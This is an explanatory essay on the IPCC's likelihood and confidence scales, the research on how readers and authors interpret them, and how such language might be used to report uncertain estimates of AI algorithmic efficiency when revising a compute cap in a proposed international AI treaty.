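# IPCC Uncertainty Language Applied to Estimates of AI Algorithmic Efficiency

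## Why a compute cap depends on an uncertain estimate

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments. Its authors attach fixed terms such as "likely" or "high confidence" to their findings so readers can tell firm results from tentative ones. Governments negotiate those terms when they approve the short summary of each report.

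A compute cap is a legal limit on the amount of computation that anyone may use to train a single AI model. No treaty imposes one today, though researchers have drafted several that would. Because algorithms improve, the same amount of computation produces a more capable model each year, so the cap has to fall to keep limiting models to the same level of capability. How far it has to fall depends on how fast algorithms improve, and published estimates of that rate disagree widely. Climate scientists have decades of practice at presenting uncertain estimates to governments, and a future treaty body might draw on that experience.

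### Training compute as a stand-in for capability

To train an AI model, a developer runs data through it and adjusts its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, until its outputs improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, compares this total to the distance a car has travelled. Training compute differs from a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, where raising the exponent by one means ten times as much arithmetic.

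A training run's FLOP count matters because it tracks performance. Researchers have found regular curves, known as scaling laws, in which a model's errors on unseen data fall fairly smoothly as training compute, model size and data grow together. Particular skills improve less smoothly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and then scores jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and not from the models. Either way, a regulator who knows the FLOP of a planned run can make a reasonable guess at the model's general level but only a poor one at its particular skills.

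The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley that wants governments to halt work toward superintelligence, would prefer to limit capability directly. But MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that nobody can know what a model is capable of until after its training, when any dangerous model would already exist. A developer can estimate training compute before the run starts, and outsiders can check the figure by monitoring the chips.

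Training compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, because better data and algorithms can make a model outperform one trained with more compute. Work done after the main training run, such as fine-tuning on particular tasks, can add as much capability as a fivefold increase in training compute, and some methods add the equivalent of more than a twentyfold increase. There is also no agreed way to count training compute. Most published estimates cover only the final run of the main training phase, whereas the EU's rules also count fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. A treaty would have to specify what counts for its cap to be precise.

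### How a fixed cap loosens

Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. It rises when someone finds a better model design or training method, and most measurements also include gains from better data. The efficiency rate, g, is the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year. If g = 3, a capability that takes 9 units of compute today takes 3 units next year and 1 the year after.

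A cap written in FLOP therefore loosens without anyone touching it. To hold the permitted capability where it was, the cap has to fall at the rate g:

new cap = old cap / g^t

where t is the time in years. Take a cap of 10^24 FLOP, g = 3 and a gap of two years. The divisor is 3 × 3 = 9, and the revised cap is about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. If the parties leave the cap at 10^24 instead, then after two years a developer can lawfully train a model that would have needed 9 × 10^24 FLOP on the day of signing.

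The formula follows arithmetically from the definition of g and does not appear in any treaty. It assumes that g stays constant over the period and that small training runs gain as much from new algorithms as large ones. Either assumption could be wrong.

Errors in g also compound over time. If two experts' estimates of g differ by some factor, their revised caps after t years differ by that factor raised to the power t. For example, the caps for g = 3 and g = 4 differ by about a factor of four after five years. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a much wider range of estimates, from 3 to 60. At g = 60, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would fall to about 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP after two years, 1/400 of the cap for g = 3.

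A disclosure from December 2026 suggests that the loosening already matters in practice. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, announced that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and attributed much of the recent gain to better algorithms. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) adds that Anthropic once backed 10^26 FLOP as a starting point for regulation and has recommended 10^25 since June. One company's remark is not a measurement of g. It also seems to conflict with the figure of roughly 10^27 FLOP for leading models in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), although McCandlish's "most" leaves room for a few much larger runs. Developers usually keep these numbers secret, which is part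 of why g is so hard to estimate.

### A draft treaty with numbers in it

The most concrete proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written by MIRI staff. It contains draft treaty articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. The articles are meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until it is safe to do so. They sort training runs by size.

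| Training compute of the run | Rule in the 2025 draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report in advance; US and Chinese inspectors must approve; monitoring during the run |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibition |

A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement. People could keep using those models, and the coalition could grant exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. All the numbers are open to change, and Scher and colleagues call them guesses.

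The 10^24 FLOP cap is deliberately low. A run of that size costs around a million dollars and uses less compute than well-known 2025 models such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take, so the drafters wanted a margin, partly to allow for better algorithms. That margin is small. MIRI imagines the agreement taking effect one to two years after drafting. If it takes two years and algorithmic efficiency triples each year (g = 3), a 10^24 FLOP run when the treaty takes effect would match a 9 × 10^24 FLOP run at the time of drafting, which is more compute than either 2025 model used.

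The draft's second defence is a ban on research that makes AI training more efficient. The ban aims to reduce g to 1, so that the cap would never need to change. Scher and colleagues do not count on complete success. They want inspectors to monitor the middle band of training runs partly so that the coalition can detect any progress made despite the ban and adjust the thresholds. However, a working ban would also end the supply of new published models that researchers now use to estimate g.

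A falling cap is also harder to enforce. The draft lets people keep clusters of up to sixteen H100s (an Nvidia chip for AI work) outside monitored facilities because such a cluster would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But it would reach the revised cap of 1.1 × 10^23 in about 81 days. Scher and colleagues accept that, at g = 3, the maximum size of an unmonitored cluster would also have to shrink threefold each year.

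*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews other proposals, with thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. Some of these thresholds are outright limits, and others are the point at which oversight begins. Several of the proposals provide for regular revision, and one has the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to do it. Even with annual meetings, if g = 3, a cap that was exactly right at one meeting is three times too loose by the next.

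Unlike a cap, the thresholds now in law let a developer who crosses them continue training, but they impose duties such as safety testing and incident reporting. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act, according to the text of 27 July 2026 on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* page, and 10^26 FLOP in California's Senate Bill 53.

The European case shows that a threshold may stay the same even when officials can change it. The Act obliges the European Commission to amend the threshold when developments such as algorithmic improvements make that necessary. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, by April 2026, experts and EU governments had asked for an update and the Commission had not committed to one. The worry was that tens of models would soon cross the threshold, which is if anything a reason to raise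 it. A threshold that singles out the largest models has to rise as developers spend more, whereas a cap that holds capability constant has to fall. Disputes over g would be sharper under such a cap because every reduction takes something away from somebody.

### The IPCC and its two layers of text

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988, and 195 governments now belong to it. Every several years it recruits scientists to assess the published research, and it does none of its own. Three working groups cover the physical science of climate, the impacts of climate change, and ways of limiting it. Governments and observer organisations nominate the authors, and an elected bureau, mostly scientists, selects them. Most authors work at universities and research institutes, and the IPCC does not pay them. The 2021 physical science volume had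 234 authors and drew on more than 14,000 publications.

Each volume has two main layers. One is the chapters, whose conclusions the authors decide. Outside experts and governments comment on the drafts, and the authors must respond. Governments then accept the finished chapters as a whole, without going through the wording.

The Summary for Policymakers condenses well over a thousand pages of chapters into a few dozen. The authors draft it, and government delegates then approve it line by line with the authors present. Its statements cite the chapter sections they are based on. Ministers and journalists mostly read the summary, so the wording that governments approved is what spreads.

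Both layers can include uncertain numbers. The 2021 volume gives a best estimate of 3°C for the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, with a "likely" range of 2.5 to 4°C, and the range appears in both the approved summary and the chapter. But no country's legal obligations change when the IPCC revises that range. Under the Paris Agreement, each country sets its own emissions target, and the science is one consideration among many. A compute cap that followed the formula would tie the law directly to the estimate, because the value of g the parties adopted would determine exactly how many FLOP a developer may use.

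Suppose an AI panel modeled on the IPCC existed and reported g = 3 with a 90% interval of 2 to 5 (the figures are invented). A cap of 10^24 FLOP, revised after two years, would fall to 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP under the central estimate, and to 2.5 × 10^23 or 4 × 10^22 FLOP at the ends of the interval. A chapter of the panel's report could include all these figures and the reasons for them. It is much less clear whether the summary that governments approve should give the central estimate alone, the interval, or a verbal rating of how far to trust either. The cap must also be definite enough for a developer planning a run of 10^23 FLOP to know whether that run is legal.

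## What the IPCC's likelihood and confidence terms mean

IPCC authors can present an uncertain quantity as a single estimate, a range or a verbal rating of the evidence. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the current rules for choosing among these and defines two scales. Likelihood terms give the probability of an outcome, and confidence levels rate how well the evidence supports a finding.

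### The likelihood scale

Each likelihood term corresponds to a range of probabilities.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely (extra term) | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not (extra term) | above 50%, up to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
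| Extremely unlikely (extra term) | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The extra terms come from the Fourth Assessment Report of 2007, which used them only occasionally. Later authors may use them where they fit.

The ranges overlap. "Likely" means 66 to 100%, so an outcome with a 97% probability is likely, very likely and extremely likely at once. An author who writes "likely" claims a probability of at least about two-thirds but doesn't specify how much higher. The boundaries are also fuzzy, so it doesn't matter whether 65% strictly qualifies.

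Authors often apply a term to a range of values. For example, the "likely" range of 2.5 to 4°C for warming from doubled carbon dioxide leaves up to a third of the probability outside it. Readers cannot tell from the word "likely" how much of that probability lies above 4°C and how much below 2.5°C.

The probabilities can come from statistics, models or structured questioning of experts. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer that authors give numbers, such as 90 to 95%, or a full probability distribution when they know enough to do so. They also warn that readers may interpret the same word differently when the consequences are more serious.

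The term "about as likely as not" is easy to misuse. It means that the probability lies between 33 and 66%, so authors who don't know the probability may not use it and have to describe the state of the evidence instead.

### Evidence, agreement and confidence

Before using either scale, authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its type (theory, observations, models or expert judgement), amount, quality and consistency. Evidence is usually most robust when several independent, high-quality lines of evidence support the same conclusion.

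Authors also rate agreement as low, medium or high, based on agreement across the scientific community and not just among the chapter's authors. Consistent evidence does not guarantee agreement, since three small, flawed studies with the same result may convince few people.

The two ratings form a grid, and the guidance for authors depends on where a finding falls in it.

| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
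|---|---|---|---|
| **High agreement** | Confidence or probability if possible | Confidence or probability if possible | Confidence or probability |
| **Medium agreement** | No specific rule | No specific rule | Confidence or probability if possible |
| **Low agreement** | Evidence and agreement ratings only | No specific rule | Confidence or probability if possible |

When authors cannot assign a confidence level or probability, they report their ratings of evidence and agreement, for example "medium evidence, high agreement". The drafters later explained that, for combinations of these ratings without a specific rule, authors should assign a confidence level whenever they can.

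Confidence has five levels: very low, low, medium, high and very high. It rises towards the top right of the grid, but no fixed formula links cells to levels, so two teams may assign different levels to the same pair of ratings. IPCC authors should report low or very low confidence findings only on matters of major concern, and explain why they are reporting them. Confidence is not a probability, so "high confidence" does not mean 80% or any other number.

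A coin toss illustrates the difference between the likelihood and confidence scales. Suppose a coin has come up heads in about half of ten thousand tosses. Heads on the next toss is about as likely as not, and confidence in that statement is very high. More tosses could raise the confidence but would leave the probability at 50%. If the coin were bent and nobody had tossed it, someone forced to bet might still say 50%, but with almost no evidence for that number.

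Climate findings are often less clear-cut. A 2019 IPCC report concluded that the extent of Arctic sea ice had "very likely" decreased for every month of the year since 1979. "Very likely" might be the result of a statistical analysis of the ice record, in which case a confidence level would show how much the authors trust that analysis. But it could also be their overall judgment, after allowing for any flaws in the analysis. A confidence level would then seem to repeat what the likelihood term already conveys.

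The IPCC's rules allow a likelihood to be read either as a frequency, as in classical statistics, or as a credence, meaning a person's degree of belief, because it can come from statistics or from expert judgement. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, argues that neither reading fits every case.

### What authors may state about a quantity

Six criteria, labelled A to F, match the form of a statement to what authors know.

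| Criterion | What authors know about the quantity | What they may state |
|---|---|---|
| A | It is ambiguous, or they poorly understand or cannot measure the processes behind it | Evidence and agreement ratings, but no confidence level |
| B | Its sign but not its size | A confidence level if possible, otherwise evidence and agreement |
| C | Its order of magnitude | A confidence level if possible, otherwise evidence and agreement |
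| D | A range | A likelihood or probability for the range if possible, otherwise only a confidence level |
| E | The probability of an event or of a range of outcomes | A likelihood, for which confidence should be high or very high |
| F | A full probability distribution | The distribution as a graph or percentiles, for which confidence should be high or very high |

Each criterion also requires an explanation. Under A, authors describe what drives the quantity and what would make it positive or negative. Under B, they explain why they don't expect a change in the opposite direction. Under C, if an order of magnitude depends heavily on particular assumptions, they must also rate their confidence in those assumptions.

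From D onwards, authors must also estimate structural uncertainty, the possibility that their models or concepts are wrong in some basic way. Experts tend to underestimate structural uncertainty, which is different from uncertainty about the numbers that go into a model.

The difference between D and E matters for a compute cap. Suppose an AI panel put the efficiency rate g between 2 and 5 (invented figures). Under D, it could report that range with medium confidence and give no probability. To call the same range a 90% interval, it would need the high confidence that E requires. A treaty body that received only the medium-confidence range would not know how often to expect values outside it.

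Different parts of a quantity's range can also meet different criteria. In 2007 the IPCC judged warming from doubled carbon dioxide likely to be between 2 and 4.5°C and very unlikely to be below 1.5°C. It could not exclude values well above 4.5°C, and the evidence did not allow it to assign them a probability.

### Reaching and explaining a judgement

The ratings depend on expert judgement, so authors have to explain them in a traceable account, the passage in a chapter where they describe the evidence and agreement behind a finding. It may also cover the standards they applied, how they reconciled conflicting lines of evidence, and what they assumed. A reader who sees "medium confidence" in a summary can look up this passage to find out why the rating isn't higher.

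Groups of experts tend to converge on a view and become too sure of it. They can also anchor on an earlier estimate and adjust it less than new evidence warrants. As one remedy, Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that each author write down a private assessment of the uncertainty before the group discusses it. Otherwise the group may overlook important views and settle on too narrow a range.

Authors should also describe the improbable extremes, or tails, of a distribution, which a central estimate alone would leave out. Risk depends on consequences as well as probability, so an outcome with a 5% chance may matter more to a government than the most probable one.

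Conditional findings need two ratings, one for the condition and one for what follows from it. Authors may be unsure whether a region will warm by 4°C but quite sure what that much warming would do to its crops. With a single rating, readers could not tell which part was uncertain. The formula for a revised cap is similar, because its arithmetic is certain but the value of g is not.

People react worse to a 10% chance of dying than to the equivalent 90% chance of surviving, so Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend that authors consider giving both. Where the evidence is overwhelming, authors can state a finding as fact without qualifiers, as IPCC authors did in 2007 when they called the warming of the climate system "unequivocal".

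### From the Third Assessment to the Sixth

The IPCC first gave all its authors common guidance on uncertainty for the Third Assessment Report, published in 2001. The three working groups still treated uncertainty differently, and the IPCC issued a second version of the guidance for the Fourth Assessment Report.

That version (IPCC 2005) had nearly the same likelihood scale as today but defined confidence numerically. Very high confidence meant at least a 9 in 10 chance of being correct, high about 8 in 10, medium about 5 in 10, low about 2 in 10, and very low less than 1 in 10. Both scales therefore expressed probabilities, and authors had to work out whether "medium confidence" differed from "about as likely as not". The groups again made different choices: the physical science group mostly used likelihood, the impacts group used both scales, and the group on limiting climate change used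 only ratings of evidence and agreement.

In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures. It recommended that authors stop using the confidence scale to put subjective probabilities on ill-defined outcomes. It also asked for traceable accounts for all ratings, and for probabilities only where there was enough evidence for them. The IPCC responded by removing the numbers from the confidence scale in its 2010 rules, as its *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* explains (AR4 and AR5 are the Fourth and Fifth Assessment Reports). "High confidence" therefore meant about 80% in AR4, published in 2007, but has had no numerical meaning since AR5.

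The criteria also changed. In 2005 they formed a hierarchy, and authors were supposed to move as far through it towards full probabilities as they felt was appropriate. The 2010 version has almost the same six criteria but no longer ranks them, and authors choose the form that gives readers the most information.

The IPCC deliberately left the rules alone for the Sixth Assessment, so that its findings would be comparable with those of the Fifth.

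### How authors have used the terms

Janzwood, whom Dethier cites, examined three special reports that the IPCC published in 2018 and 2019 on warming of 1.5°C, land, and the oceans and ice. Janzwood counted the uncertainty terms in each report and interviewed twelve authors from the two later ones, along with two members of the IPCC's elected bureau.

Confidence levels made up 79%, 94% and 98.5% of the uncertainty terms in the three Summaries for Policymakers. Ratings of evidence and agreement were common in the chapters, but the summaries contained almost none of them and almost no statements of low certainty. Authors said this was because space was short and governments wanted to hear what scientists knew. One author expected delegates to ask why a low-confidence finding was included at all. An AI panel with the same habits might leave a poorly supported estimate of g out of its summary,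 even though a cap revision would need some value for g.

The authors also disagreed about what the terms meant. Most treated the grid of evidence and agreement as a conversion table, turning limited evidence and high agreement, for example, into medium confidence. Two thought that stating a confidence level also meant taking personal responsibility for the finding. Some teams wrote their text first and added the terms afterwards.

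IPCC authors had more trouble with the likelihood terms. One chapter team had quantitative projections for glaciers but thought the underlying models were too simple, so it reported medium confidence instead of a likelihood term. One of its authors admitted that the team had not done this consistently. Other authors disagreed about whether a likelihood term already implied high confidence or needed a separate confidence rating.

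Janzwood recommended that authors link each likelihood term to the analysis that produced it and rate their confidence in the finding separately. Janzwood also recommended that each chapter team set its own rules at the start for converting evidence and agreement into confidence. Only two of the fourteen people interviewed had worked on a physical science volume, so the interviews are weaker evidence about those volumes, where likelihood terms are most common.

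### Can a probability come with only medium confidence?

Criteria E and F call for high or very high confidence behind any probability. But the 2010 rules let authors omit the confidence level when it is high or very high, which suggests that they may give a probability with lower confidence if they state the confidence level.

IPCC reports have used likelihood and confidence terms together. The Fifth Assessment judged climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, likely to be between 1.5 and 4.5°C (high confidence) and very unlikely to exceed 6°C (medium confidence). The Sixth gave a very likely range of 2 to 5°C, with only medium confidence in the upper end.

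The two statements from the Fifth Assessment are awkward to combine. If sensitivity is likely to be between 1.5 and 4.5°C, all other values, including those above 6°C, have a combined probability of at most about 33%. The first statement therefore implies, with high confidence, that a value above 6°C is unlikely. The second rates such a value very unlikely, with medium confidence. This gives readers two probability ranges for the same outcome, each with a different confidence level, and they may not know which to use.

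Casey Helgeson, Richard Bradley and Brian Hill proposed a model in which both pairs are correct. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, a critical reply, describes the model. Authors begin with many probability distributions for a quantity and sort them by plausibility. The most plausible form a small set, which might correspond to medium confidence. Adding the next most plausible gives a larger set for high confidence, and so on. To state an outcome's probability at a given confidence level, authors report the lowest and highest probabilities that the distributions in that level's set give it.

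In their example, the medium-confidence set contains two distributions. One gives almost no chance of a climate sensitivity above 6°C, and the other gives just under 10%, so they would report "very unlikely (medium confidence)". The high-confidence set adds three more distributions. If one of these gave a 30% chance (an invented figure), the range of probabilities would widen to 0–30%, and they would report "unlikely (high confidence)".

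Confidence here applies to the probability range, not to the outcome itself, and narrowing the range lowers confidence. A government could use the confidence rating to choose between ranges, planning for the wider one if it has a lot to lose and the narrower one if little is at stake.

*The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* argues that the IPCC could not apply the model coherently. The model would make sense if the distributions described objective chances, like those of a coin toss. But the published distributions for climate sensitivity mostly express incomplete knowledge of a quantity rather than physical randomness.

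The distributions could instead represent what authors might reasonably believe given all the evidence, but authors rarely have such distributions to sort. Even for climate sensitivity, which is unusually well studied, one of the first ambitious attempts to combine the different lines of evidence came only in 2020. There is also no accepted way to rank the distributions that different assumptions would produce.

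That leaves the distributions in published studies, but each of these usually reflects only part of the evidence. As an invented example, suppose two independent studies both start from even odds that climate sensitivity is below 2°C, and each lowers the chance to 10%. Each study has moved the odds from 1:1 to 1:9, so together they move them to 1:81, a chance of about 1%. The nested model would still give 10%, because it takes the range across the studies instead of combining their evidence.

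This is a serious objection to building the sets from separate studies, but a weaker one to the basic idea that people can be surer of a wide range than of a narrow one. IPCC authors already use that idea informally. When they distrust their models, they may take a range that is very likely according to the models and call it only likely. Readers then can't tell how much of the remaining uncertainty came from the models and how much the authors added.

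Mach and colleagues proposed in 2017 to drop the confidence scale. That would end the confusion between the scales, but authors would still need some way to rate the evidence. For example, the IPCC gave the same range for climate sensitivity, 1.5 to 4.5°C, in 1990, 1995, 2001 and 2013. The range alone does not show that the research behind it grew a great deal in that time.

### The Seventh Assessment

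The 2010 rules were still in use when work on the Seventh Assessment began. In February 2025 the IPCC's chair proposed a workshop on methods of assessment, which took place in Reading, England, in February 2026. One of its aims, according to the IPCC's *Proposals for Expert Meetings and Workshops for the Seventh Assessment Cycle* (2025), was to find out how systematic reviews could strengthen uncertainty assessments. A systematic review searches for and appraises all the studies on a question by a method fixed in advance.

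The IPCC's *Background material* (2026), a briefing paper for workshop participants, cites the 2010 note as the basis for confidence statements. Members of the workshop's steering committee wrote the paper, and the IPCC did not endorse it. They describe GRADE, a framework for judging how certain a body of evidence is, as a complement to the IPCC's rules. GRADE users typically consider bias in the studies, conflicts between them, how directly they address the question, how precise they are, and whether some results went unpublished. A checklist like this could make a rating such as "medium evidence" depend less on who assigns it.

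The committee members also wanted humans to keep assigning the confidence and likelihood ratings, partly because research showed that general-purpose language models tended to be overconfident. This finding applies to models available by early 2026 and may not hold for later ones.

Neither workshop could change the rules. The IPCC (2026) stresses that the results of the knowledge systems workshop are recommendations, which author teams, the bureau or member governments would have to take up. The first report of the new cycle, on climate change and cities, is due for approval in March 2027. That report's leaders planned to adopt recommendations from the methods workshop where possible while their authors were still writing.

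## How readers interpret the terms

The IPCC defines its likelihood terms in every report, but readers may not use the definitions. Psychologists have tested this by showing people sentences that contain the terms and asking what probability the authors had in mind.

### Readers of IPCC sentences

*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) describes a study of 223 people from the University of Illinois community, about 60% of them students. Each read 13 sentences based on the 2007 IPCC report. For every sentence, they gave their best estimate of the probability the authors intended, plus the lowest and highest values they thought the authors could have meant. One group got no guidance, and another could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. A third group saw the official numerical range beside each term,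 and a fourth saw a narrower range inside the official one.

Participants' estimates were closer to 50% than the official definitions are. Among people who saw only the verbal terms, the median reading of "very likely" was 86%, and a quarter of participants put it below 70%. The median for "very unlikely" was 33%, although the term officially means at most 10%. Among people who also saw numbers, the medians were 90% and 17%. Many people also ranked the terms in the wrong order, for instance by giving "likely" a higher probability than "very likely". Adding numbers reduced the share who did this from 64% to 50%.

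Budescu and others then repeated the test in 24 countries and 17 languages, using eight sentences, and collected almost 11,000 valid responses. One group could consult the table, and the other saw the official range in each sentence. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes the same drift toward 50% in every sample. The next table gives the share of estimates outside the official range in each of the two studies.

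| Term | US: no guidance | US: table available | US: numbers in sentence | 24 countries: table available | 24 countries: numbers in sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 75% | 58% | 53% | 81% | 63% |
| Likely | 46% | 46% | 37% | 62% | 52% |
| Unlikely | 55% | 43% | 36% | 63% | 57% |
| Very unlikely | 79% | 67% | 60% | 84% | 68% |

Some of these misses are small. "Very likely" covers only ten percentage points, so a reader who answers 86% counts as wrong despite being close. To get enough sentences with "unlikely" and "very unlikely", researchers in the US study rewrote four of the IPCC's sentences, and three of those became double negatives. One said it was very unlikely that heat waves would not become more frequent. Some of the high readings of "very unlikely" may come from people losing track of the negatives.

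Readers who interpret the terms as closer to 50% than intended could favor a higher or lower compute cap as a result. Suppose an AI panel reported that the efficiency rate g was very likely above 2 and very unlikely above 5 (invented figures). These readers would underestimate the chance that g exceeds 2, which would support a smaller cut to the cap, but overestimate the chance that it exceeds 5, which would support a larger cut.

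### Other scales and formats

The drift is weaker with some other scales. US intelligence agencies use seven terms whose ranges do not overlap, and "likely" means 55 to 80%. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested this scale on 924 people, about half of them Australian, using eight sentences from intelligence reports. Without numbers, 59% of best estimates fell inside the official range, compared with 82% when numbers were given in brackets. With a link to the table of definitions, only 64% did, and fewer than half of the people who had the link opened it. Wintle and colleagues report that readers in the 24-country study opened the table only one time in eight.

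Readers of the intelligence sentences took "likely" to mean 73% on average, which is above the middle of its range. In a US survey that used IPCC sentences, the average was 54%. The difference might come from the scales or the subject matter. Budescu told SciDev.Net that people's views about climate change may have influenced their estimates in the 24-country study, even though the researchers asked them not to give opinions (Verma, Howgego and Padma, 2014). The first US study found no consistent link between people's environmental attitudes and their interpretations of the terms, but two later studies by Budescu's group did.

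Another remedy is to change the definitions. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, derived ranges from what people said the words meant to them in daily use. They set the boundaries using American answers and checked them against Australian and British readings of the IPCC sentences. About 40% of those readings agreed with the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. Such a change would make new IPCC reports harder to compare with old ones, but a new AI panel would not have this problem because it would have no earlier reports.

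A forecast can also give numbers without words. In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) gave 1,202 people in the United States and Canada a forecast about whether half of a group of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive. The forecast used NATO's scale, in which "likely" means 60 to 90%. Among people who had seen the full scale beforehand, 40% gave a best estimate inside the official range when the forecast used only words, compared with 69% when it used both words and numbers and 69% when it used only numbers.

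In the words-only group, the median estimates for "likely" and "unlikely" were both close to 50%. More than a third of that group answered between 49 and 51%, compared with 9% of those who saw both formats and 6% of those who saw only numbers. The phrase "half" the civilians may have suggested 50% to some people, but the other groups read it too. About one in nine people in the words-only group answered roughly 50% and gave no range around it. Mandel and Irwin suspect that such readers do not translate the words into quantities.

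### When the outcome is severe or the term is negative

People may interpret the same word differently depending on how serious the event is. *Communicating uncertainty* (Patt and Dessai, 2005) describes an experiment with science students in Boston. Some students played weather forecasters and chose words for a 10% chance of either a hurricane or a light early snowfall. Others played television viewers and estimated the probability meant by "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely". The forecasters chose more serious-sounding words for the hurricane than for the snowfall, and the viewers gave the phrase a lower probability when it described the hurricane.

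If speakers exaggerate and listeners discount by the same amount, the two errors cancel. IPCC authors use a fixed scale, so they do not exaggerate, and readers who still discount will underestimate the probability of the worst outcomes. But in an earlier experiment on doctors' statements, people who knew that several illnesses were equally common read the same phrase as a higher probability for the more serious ones, though their estimates dropped when the illness was life-threatening. Readers could therefore take a warning that algorithms might improve extremely fast to mean a higher or lower probability than its authors intended.

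A reader can also get the probability right and still draw the wrong conclusion. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues ran eight experiments with 4,150 participants for *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (2025). In the first two, UK residents read "unlikely" as 19% and 24% on average, within the official range of 0 to 33%. This conflicts with earlier studies of IPCC sentences, in which readers' estimates drifted strongly from the official ranges.

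About half of the people who saw "unlikely" thought that the scientist using it disagreed with other scientists. Only about a quarter thought so when the scientist said "a small probability" or "a small possibility". In the second experiment, 60% of people asked to pick an "unlikely" sea-level rise chose a value that none of the climate models had produced, compared with 11% for "a small possibility".

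Using numbers avoided much of this problem. In a later experiment with 802 people, participants guessed that 42 out of 100 scientists would agree that warming of 3°C was "unlikely", and that 62 would agree that it had "a 10–33% probability". The effect shrank or disappeared when a projection went beyond what people already expected, so it may depend on the topic. If it carried over to AI, delegates who read that a g above 5 was "unlikely" might infer that the panel's experts were divided or that no study had found a rate that high.

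### Delegates and IPCC authors

Most of these participants were students or members of the public. In the closest test of actual negotiators, Patt and Dessai interviewed 123 attendees, including members of national delegations, at the UN climate conference in Milan in December 2003. They repeated the Boston experiment with a severe outcome, avalanches that would destroy alpine towns, and a mild one, mosquitoes spreading uphill. Answers for the two outcomes differed in the same direction as the students' had, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

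The attendees were no more accurate than the students. Converted into numbers, their answers averaged 29%, compared with 20% for the students. An even split between the two correct categories would have averaged about 13.5%. Attendees who said they had read the IPCC's report or its summary, 75 of the 123, did no better than the others. National delegates did not differ significantly from the rest, though with so few people only a large difference would have shown up.

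N. H. Ravindranath, who helped draft an IPCC summary in 2014, saw no need to change the format. Ravindranath told Verma and colleagues that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the terms and that none had seriously objected. The lack of objections is weak evidence that they understood the terms the same way. If one delegate reads "likely" as 55% and another reads it as 90%, neither has a reason to complain unless they compare numbers. Budescu and colleagues call this an illusion of communication.

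IPCC authors disagree about the terms too. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2018 survey of authors from the Sixth Assessment cycle. Of the physical scientists, 87% said they were familiar or very familiar with the IPCC's guidance on confidence, compared with 64% of the social scientists and engineers. About 80% of the physical scientists followed it always or very frequently, compared with half of the engineers. Only 16 physical scientists answered these questions, so their percentages are rough.

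Respondents gave slightly more weight to evidence than to agreement when assigning confidence levels. Only 12% followed the guidance and declined to assign a level when evidence and agreement were both low. One respondent never used confidence levels or likelihood terms, reasoning that a single confidence statement could not adequately represent both evidence and agreement.

Kause and colleagues also asked for the probability range behind four combinations of terms. These are the shares of answers that fell inside the official range:

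| Combination | Inside the official range |
|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

The official ranges do not change with the confidence level, but IPCC authors gave wider ranges, closer to 50%, when they saw "medium confidence". They seem to have used the confidence level to discount the probability. In the model by Helgeson, Bradley and Hill, wider ranges go with higher confidence, so IPCC authors do not read the two scales together as that model requires.

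All of these experiments asked individuals for quick estimates with nothing at stake. None of the participants had to draft a legal rule from the terms or decide whether a developer had broken one. Negotiators have weeks to study a text, can question the scientists in the room, and bring lawyers. These advantages might correct many misreadings, but negotiators also have a motive to choose the reading that suits their country.

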